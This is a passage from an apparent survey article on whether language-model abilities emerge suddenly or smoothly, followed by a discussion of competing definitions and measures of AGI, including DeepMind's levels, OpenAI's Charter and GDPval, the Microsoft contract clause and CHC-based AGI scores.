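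In these experiments, accuracy starts to improve once the loss falls below 2.2, and then climbs gradually. That starting point remains when the metric changes, but the improvement is less dramatic than the near-instant appearance of abilities that Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain.

It is also unclear which ability starts to improve at the elbow. MMLU requires the model to choose a lettered option, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps on it to models learning the multiple-choice format. A model might know a good deal of history or law before it can match an answer to its letter. The jump would then reflect a real change in how the model handles the exam format, but it would be little evidence of better knowledge or reasoning.

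### Why a smooth measure may not give a forecast

If some measure improves smoothly, it should be possible to extend the curve and predict the jump. Wei agrees that this would be very significant, but had not seen anyone do it. Schaeffer, who led the 2023 critique, later helped explain why it is difficult. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced each step in calculating multiple-choice accuracy, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked the compute used to train it.

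On ARC Challenge, a set of exam questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer, but only about 40% did when the score was the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options. Converting this relative probability to accuracy weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score instead did not restore it.

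Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives 0.02 to the correct option and 0.01 to a wrong one, and a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct option has doubled, in line with the trend, but the larger model now answers wrongly. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too. Du and colleagues raise the same objection to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, which reported smooth improvement in how well models predict the correct options. The models also got better at predicting the wrong options, and the two trends diverged only late in training.

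Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, moves the elbow, where the score starts to rise, to weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They described a model's score as B + A × max(E − loss, 0), where B is the score before the ability appears, A is the slope afterwards and E is the loss at the elbow. They modelled E as k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and fitted the constants k, α and C to small models. To predict when a model without fine-tuning will show the ability from a prompt with a few examples, they extrapolated the formula down to that number of examples.

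They fitted the formula on models with 3 billion parameters and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss at the elbow was within 0.1 of the actual loss. The method worked for models with up to 4.3 times as much training computation on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice as much on the other two. They also predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve problems from APPS, a hard coding benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

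These results weaken the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle, even where the elbow is real. But the predictions reach only a short way ahead. Snell and colleagues contrast their factor of four with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on abilities already past the elbow. They made their predictions for benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded, so they knew what kind of change to look for. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It may hasten a change inside the model or only bring out something the model can already do.

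Other researchers have had more success predicting which set of training text will produce better results, an easier task because it doesn't require knowing when a new ability will appear. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 bodies of text. With continuous metrics, results on five benchmarks, including MMLU, were more than 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the final computation.

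### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Both sides usually argued from plots with one model at each size. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found in their addition models suggest an explanation that fits neither side. Each run either succeeds or fails, but the share of runs that succeed can rise gradually with size. Suppose that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four successive sizes. If a researcher trains one model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, with a probability of 23%. The plot would suggest a threshold between the second and third sizes, even though the success rate rises by the same 20 percentage points at every step.

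The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so the clusters are not an artefact of exact match. For a more realistic task, they took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the text was from MMLU, most models scored near 0% because they failed to give a valid option. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every model scored at about the level of guessing or better.

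The loss on MMLU also formed two clusters, and in some conditions it showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the metric caused the jumps. However, the models were relearning a skill after partial damage, which may differ from learning it for the first time. Training many large models from scratch would be a better test, but it is far too expensive.

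*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for jumps within single training runs. It tested five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. On simple tasks, such as repeating a sequence from earlier in the prompt, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied with the seed. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did.

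A probability can look flat while it makes large relative gains, for example from 0.0001 to 0.01, so this plot alone can't show whether the jump comes from the model or the metric. The researchers therefore also experimented with the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each position. They copied the patterns for the most influential parts of the network from just after the jump into the model from just before it, and the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance. This links the jump to a specific change inside the network, so the choice of metric alone doesn't explain it. The evidence covers small models and mostly single prompts, and it concerns copying and completing patterns, which is very different from solving an unfamiliar problem.

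### Jumps during reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

A reasoning model's scores may be plotted against the amount of reinforcement learning it has received. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved, plotted against the logarithm of computation. Scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. The curve makes the later scores predictable, though its middle might look like a sudden jump if seen alone. But the fits become stable only when they exclude the start of training, up to about 1,500 hours of processor time, which is when a new ability would first appear.

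The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-shaped curve with one that rises steadily against the logarithm of computation. Both match the scores used for fitting, but the better predictor of later scores varies between training runs and benchmarks. An average over five benchmarks is also smoother than the curves for some of the individual benchmarks.

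*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much sharper change. The researchers wrote programming puzzles in a new syntax so that the puzzles could not have appeared in any model's training data. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. Rewarding each passed test case helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then improved quickly to nearly 100%.

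The metric argument may apply here because the score is all-or-nothing. The share of test cases passed during those 450 steps would show whether the model was making hidden progress. But the metric is also the reward. The model made 768 attempts per training step, so at a 0.1% success rate it would average less than one success per step to learn from. Learning speeds up as successes become more common. An all-or-nothing metric can therefore cause a real acceleration in the model's learning, whereas in the GPT-3 experiment it affected only the plot.

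Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the extreme case, in which the model never finds a correct answer and so learns nothing. More elaborate training methods did not help, but adding easier problems did, even with the same learning algorithm. The point at which the ability appears therefore depends on the mix of training problems as well as the model.

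A model can also appear to reason better because it has learned the expected answer format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares strict scoring, which requires that format, with lenient scoring, which does not. Short training mainly improved the model's formatting. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. Comparing the two scores made it possible to separate this modest gain in reasoning from the larger gain in formatting.

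When a gain appears also depends on how many attempts the metric allows. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with p = 0.01 fails 99% of the time on one attempt, but succeeds at least once in 1,024 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. If training raises p to 0.8, the single-attempt score rises from 1% to 80%, while the 1,024-attempt score barely changes. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that in a very large model, success within 1,024 attempts rose early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off, while success on a single attempt kept rising. Measuring whether the model can ever solve a problem would therefore date the gain to the early phase, while measuring how reliably it does so would show gains throughout.

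Averaging over problems changes the curve again. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of failing a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average chance of failure across a benchmark falls more slowly, along a power law, because some problems have very low success rates. The smooth benchmark curve therefore does not describe how the model performs on any one problem.

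### What the exchange settles and what it leaves open

A jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is not enough to show a sudden change in the model. Wei does not dispute this in the reply for tasks that improve smoothly under another metric. But the metric can't account for every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches this conclusion because researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds a case in which several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly together.

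Someone who calls an ability emergent can therefore expect to be asked for more than one plot. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such a claim as stronger if it survives changes of metric, prompt and question subset, and if there is evidence of a mechanism. The seed experiments are a reason to repeat the training run with different seeds as well, and the GPT-3 experiment is a reason to use a test set large enough to detect low accuracies. Outsiders can seldom do all these checks on a commercial model, because they may not have its token probabilities or earlier versions, and they can't retrain it with another seed.

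Researchers still don't know how many of the abilities on the 2022 lists would pass, or whether the clusters between seeds persist in the largest models. They also haven't agreed how steep a curve must be to count as sharp, so two people can agree that a curve bends at a loss of 2.2 but disagree about whether the bend is emergence. The most informative result would be a forecast, published before training, of when a large model will first succeed at a task that all its predecessors fail.

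## General intelligence as performance on tasks and jobs

Whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually, calling a system generally intelligent requires a decision about how many abilities it needs and how good it must be at them. The most widely quoted definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) classify a system by the tasks or jobs it can do as well as people can, regardless of how it works internally. Two of these definitions dominate the debate, one from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI.

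### The levels from Emerging to Superhuman

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a grid instead of a single threshold. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The tasks are cognitive, so a system doesn't need a body, and they include learning new skills. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, even if nobody has put it to use.

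| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems placed there in 2023 | General systems placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
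| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues define a system's overall level as the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so the group classed them as Emerging AGI. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the group's 2025 update still placed current models at Emerging.

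From Level 2 upwards, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, which makes the cut-offs much stricter than they look. Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults can program. A model that outperforms 50 of the programmers and all 900 of the others is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but the 95th percentile of adults in general. The group also changes with the task, so a model is compared with lawyers on contracts and with chemists on chemistry. No single person is as good as the median specialist in most fields, so probably nobody alive would qualify as Competent.

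Morris and colleagues grant that individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything, and for a similar reason they expect the required share of tasks to be below 100%. But they don't list the tasks, specify the share, or say whether any task is compulsory. In one place they require a system to meet the standard on "most" cognitive tasks, and in another they expect the share to be "a very high percentage". On a test of 100 tasks, a system might at least equal unskilled people on 96 and the median skilled adult on 70. That system is Competent AGI if it must meet the standard on more than half the tasks, but only Emerging if it must do so on 90%. If learning a new skill is compulsory and is among the 30 tasks on which the system falls short of the median, it is Emerging under both rules.

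They use a different rule for denying that a system is an AGI at some level: a tester need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Taken literally, this would let a critic deny the level by citing a handful of everyday tasks the system fails, even if it had passed 95% of the other tasks in a test.

The grid also has only two columns, narrow and general, although Morris and colleagues define generality as a range. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. This scale would show progress between one task and most tasks, but someone would still have to decide which level counts as AGI.

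Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, because they wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to help choose the tasks and thought testers should keep adding new ones. Two and a half years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, still found that existing tests lacked robust comparisons with human performance. Without them, nobody can calculate the percentiles, so placing a model on the grid remains a matter of judgement.

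### OpenAI's Charter and the value of work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two conditions. The system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every step.

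To apply the definition, an evaluator would need a list of the work people do, a value for each item, a comparison with human workers on each, and a measure of how much supervision the system needed, and would then check whether the system outperformed workers on more than half of the work by value. The Charter provides none of this. It doesn't specify whether physical work counts, though Morris and colleagues infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that it probably doesn't. It also doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. Morris and colleagues match the definition to Level 4, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but someone who takes "humans" to mean typical workers would put it at Level 2.

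*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is a partial test of the first condition. It covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, with about five from each sector, chosen for having the largest total pay among occupations where at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert seven hours each on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

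The graders rated work by the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts "in just over half the tasks". The two figures can both be right if one counts individual pieces of work and the other counts tasks, but they fall on opposite sides of 50%, the obvious threshold for "most".

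How ties are counted also matters. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 45% equals or beats the professionals 55% of the time, but it loses more often than it wins, and the Charter uses the word "outperform". The grading is also uncertain, since two human experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

Scores rose quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives a win rate of 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That would pass a 50% cut-off, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 met the Charter definition.

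The first limit is that each occupation contributes five tasks to the graded set, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. A model that beat professionals in six occupations out of ten would outperform people at most jobs, but not at most of the work by value if the other four occupations earned 60% of the wages. Another limit is that Patwardhan and colleagues covered only 44 of the 831 occupations in their wage data, all of them predominantly digital. Even within these, they left out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that the models seemed weaker in occupations where people have to build connections slowly or work out what a client really wants.

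Autonomy is the largest gap. In GDPval, the model gets the full context in one prompt and produces one piece of work. In a job, people often have to work out what needs doing, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models performed worse when given less context. A high score therefore shows that a model can complete well-specified assignments, which is useful to an employer but covers little of what "highly autonomous" implies.

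OpenAI has since developed GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than its predecessor. This result compares two models, so it does not show whether either outperforms professionals.

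Even a complete test of this kind would face the objection that economic value is not a cognitive property. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage, so a seven-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $350. If software later lets an expert finish it in one hour, the value falls to $50, although the task is no easier for an unaided person. The weights used to define "most economically valuable work" would therefore change as AI spread, and a system could move above or below the threshold without any change in what it can do.

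Morris and colleagues add that some tasks people associate with intelligence, such as those that need artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price, and that legal or ethical barriers can stop a capable system from earning anything. High earnings don't prove generality either. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months, but a program that only traded shares might pass this test.

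There is still a good case for the economic approach. Employers, workers and governments want to know which jobs a system can do, and a test based on real work gives better evidence of that than an exam does. But people go wrong when they treat the result as a measurement of intelligence. Aguilera Briones goes further and considers economic definitions indeterminate until there is evidence that AI has replaced labour. Morris and colleagues would not require that evidence, because they count what a system could do.

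### AGI as a condition in the Microsoft contract

AGI was for a time a condition in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, until AGI. The companies would share revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel's confirmation or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier.

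Unlike anyone else who uses the term, the panel would have had the authority to settle whether a particular system qualified. But the announcement gave no test, so the experts would have had to choose the tasks, the comparison group and the cut-off themselves, while one company stood to gain from an early decision that a system qualified and the other from a delay.

They never had to, because in April 2026 the companies amended the agreement. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) describes terms that no longer mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the AGI clause is gone, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para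 AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that neither the panel nor any formal duty to announce AGI remains. Calendar dates and a payment cap have replaced a threshold that nobody had defined in public. OpenAI's general statements have moved in a similar direction. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes the company's new principles as less concerned with a future AGI than the Charter was, and more with present issues.

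### The argument that AGI is already here

Microsoft researchers made an early and cautious version of this argument in 2023, when they reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, they showed that the model could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and they treated this breadth as a form of general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further that year, arguing that the leading language models were already AGIs. They reasoned that generality is what matters, and that these models could handle many topics, tasks and languages and learn from a few examples in a prompt. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth must come with performance, and that a model that can do mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough.

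Models have since become much more accurate, and the argument is stronger as a result. In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made it in *Nature*. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from Turing's 1950 paper and argue, as the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) recounts, that current AI would have satisfied him. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they don't look for a single decisive test. They assess evidence in increasingly demanding tiers, which is also how people judge one another's general intelligence:

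- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Few humans reach the third tier, so Chen and colleagues do not require it for general intelligence. They hold that the best language models have already passed the first two. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes some of their evidence. In a Turing test in March 2025, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, a higher rate than for the actual humans. Other models have achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems and proposed hypotheses that experiments then confirmed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General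 Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent.

Critics can object to the choice of tasks. Conversation, exams and olympiad problems are short, written and self-contained, which suits language models. Todd, writing when Claude Opus 4.6 was current, listed other tasks on which he thought models did worse than almost everyone. These included projects that last more than a couple of days (such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom), navigating simple websites, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it. Parts of the list may be out of date, since Business Standard reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

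Chen and colleagues could answer that every person also fails at many tasks and is still generally intelligent. This is a good reply to the objection that a model can't do original physics, because most people can't either. It is a weaker reply to the bathroom example, because people ordinarily count tasks that nearly every adult can do as part of human-level intelligence. A system that failed at many of those tasks would lack something that all the people it is compared with have.

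The comparison group also changes from tier to tier. The Turing test compares a model with ordinary people, while the expert tier compares it with medallists and people with doctorates. Todd thinks that beating people chosen at random is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists. But requiring a model to match specialists in every field sets a standard no individual meets, just as Level 2 does. Whether current models pass depends a good deal on whether they must match one ordinary person, one expert, or all the experts together. Success in a Turing test is weak evidence, even at a rate of 73%, which easily meets the condition Turing set. Morris and colleagues observe that such tests often show how easy people are to fool.

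Another objection is that in most of these demonstrations, someone other than the model chose the problem, stated it clearly and recognised a good answer. People sit exams under similar conditions, and we still count a good result as evidence of intelligence because we know roughly what else a person with that result can do. The same inference is unsafe for a machine, as Mitchell told Scientific American.

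A model's setup also affects its results. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work and layout. That gain is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4.1's win rate and 50%. Some people infer that models already have the raw intelligence and only need better software around them. Todd doubts this, because some of the models' failures seem to him to come from gaps in the underlying skills. He adds that if the right software is difficult to build and nobody has built it, AGI doesn't exist yet. Morris and colleagues count a system's potential, which favours the optimistic view, but they also want tests that resemble real use. They thought the image generator DALL-E 2 might be Expert in principle but only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts needed to get its best work.

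One can also reject the comparison with people altogether. We infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour partly because we assume their minds work much like ours. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so similar behaviour may have a quite different origin. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that enough training data can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason. Someone who defines intelligence by output can dismiss this objection, because the origin of an answer does not matter under that definition. For anyone else, performance on familiar kinds of task does not settle whether a model is intelligent.

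*Turing cycles* makes what may be the most important objection, that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the two were the same. A system can be generally intelligent, in the sense that it copes with many unrelated kinds of problem, without being able to take over most paid work or match skilled adults in most fields. There is now substantial evidence that language models are generally intelligent in this sense. But readers who know AGI from OpenAI's Charter or from Level 2 will think one of the stronger claims is being made, and olympiad medals and Turing tests don't establish those.

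### How the wording changes the forecast

Definitions of AGI also affect predictions about when it will arrive. In 2023, the AI Impacts project surveyed AI researchers about two milestones. According to Aguilera Briones, the median date for high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The median date for full automation of labour was 2116.

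The 69-year gap is odd given the survey's wording. Full automation of labour meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not they had replaced the workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and full automation of labour should come no later than the task milestone. Respondents may have pictured isolated problems when they read "task" and whole careers, with colleagues and responsibilities, when they read "occupation". Quoting only one of these dates as the experts' forecast for AGI misrepresents what they believe. Both forecasts also predate the recent reasoning models, so the gap between them is more informative than either date alone.

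Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and for the "first general AI system". The weaker version requires a single system to pass several tests on a computer, including an old video game and the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam. The stronger version adds tougher tests, including directing a robot to assemble a model car. Forecasters have long expected the stronger version to be achieved years after the weaker one, so someone who doesn't regard physical skill as part of general intelligence has little reason to use the later date.

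Todd's forecasts also differ by milestone. He puts the chance that AI can automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%, and he thinks revenue trends suggest that systems will be capable of a wide range of jobs by 2030. He would prefer people to use specific milestones like these instead of the term "AGI". AI Futures, a forecasting group, already uses such milestones. One is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is far above Competent AGI and doesn't depend on whether anyone would pay for the work.

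## General intelligence as a profile of human cognitive abilities

A list of tasks or jobs doesn't show which mental abilities a system needs to do them. Psychologists have studied these abilities in people for more than a century, and two groups of AI researchers have used that work to assess machines one ability at a time. One group adds the results into a single AGI score, while the other, at Google DeepMind, keeps them separate as a profile.

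### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence comes from statistical analysis of test scores. When many people take short tests of different abilities, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and mentally rotating shapes, those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. The correlation is usually stronger between two memory tests than between a memory test and a vocabulary test. Factor analysis is a method of finding a few underlying variables that could account for these correlations.

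CHC theory arranges cognitive abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, the ability to search a complicated picture quickly. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including memory, processing speed and reasoning about new problems. The top layer is a single general factor, g, which stands for whatever makes people who are good at one kind of test tend to be good at the rest.

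CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. If everyone were equally good at recognising faces, scores on face recognition tests would not vary, and factor analysis would not find the ability, however much people relied on it. So although the list of CHC abilities is a well-tested account of these differences, it may not include everything a mind requires.

### The AGI score and its ten abilities

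In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They chose CHC theory as their basis because they consider it the best-supported model of human intelligence, and because almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it. They derived ten components from its broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score. A system is an AGI if it scores 100%.

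Each component is divided into parts with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (finding a rule from examples) is worth four points, deduction two, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) two, planning one and adaptation one. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

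| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
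| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning accounted for 13 of those points, and visual and auditory processing for another 10. GPT-4 had scored zero in visual and auditory processing because Hendrycks and colleagues judged that it could not see images or hear sound. A third of the gain therefore reflects new kinds of input and output, which matter under a definition that includes the senses but are weak evidence that the newer model thinks better.

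Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. They failed all the tasks that required recalling something from an earlier occasion, such as the ending of a draft novel the user showed the system yesterday or the plot of a film from last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia, because the system has to learn the context again in every interaction. Similarly, in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called current models "kind of frozen" after release and listed learning from experience among the obstacles to AGI, which he expected in five to eight years (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

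In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores on their website only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57% shouldn't be quoted as the score of current systems. Hendrycks and colleagues had written in October 2025 that the remaining barriers made a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues also set their threshold higher than their definition suggests. They explain that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything tested, and that it doesn't correspond to having a college degree. An engineer with a doctorate who has forgotten all her calculus and cannot keep a beat would lose three points and miss the threshold. If many well-educated adults score 90%, a machine that scores 92% would match the comparison group in the definition but still miss the threshold. Nobody can say how often this happens,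 because the published scores don't include results from a sample of people who took the same tests.

### One profile and several totals

Adding the ten scores is one way to combine them. Under the other rules in the table, the same GPT-5 profile can look like substantial progress or none. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

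| Rule for combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 57% |
| Median | 25% | 50% |
| Abilities with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Abilities with at least nine points | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |

By the mean, GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI and has doubled its predecessor's score. By the last two rules, it has made no progress at all, which is hard to believe given that the mathematics score rose from four points to ten between the two models. But the mean can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%, though Hendrycks and colleagues cite such a system as an example of functional impairment. They warn that the total could be misleading and recommend publishing the profile beside it.

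They acknowledge that equal weights are also a choice. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, and 50% if the three kinds of memory did instead.

The rule for combining the scores does not affect which systems count as AGI at the chosen threshold of 100%. The mean, minimum and geometric mean each reach 100% only if every score is 100%, whatever the weights. The rule does affect how close other systems appear to be to AGI, and which systems pass any lower threshold. A claim that a model is "57% of the way to AGI", or that it is AGI-adjacent because it has passed 80% or 90%, therefore depends on the rule.

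### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the mean because it is compensatory, which means that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. General intelligence, on this view, needs at least adequate competence in every essential ability. Fourati's alternative starts from the generalised mean, a formula in which an exponent p controls how much compensation is possible. For n scores s₁ to sₙ:

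AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. A system with two abilities, one at 100% and the other at 25%, scores 62.5% by the ordinary mean, 50% by the geometric mean, 40% by the harmonic mean and 25% by the minimum. If both abilities were at 62.5%, the score would be 62.5% for every value of p.

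Fourati calculates the score for every p between −1 and 1, plots the scores as a curve, and divides the area under the curve by the width of the range, which gives the average score. The curve for an uneven profile falls steeply as p decreases, so the area under it is small.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
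| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati worked from an earlier total for GPT-5, which was one point higher.)

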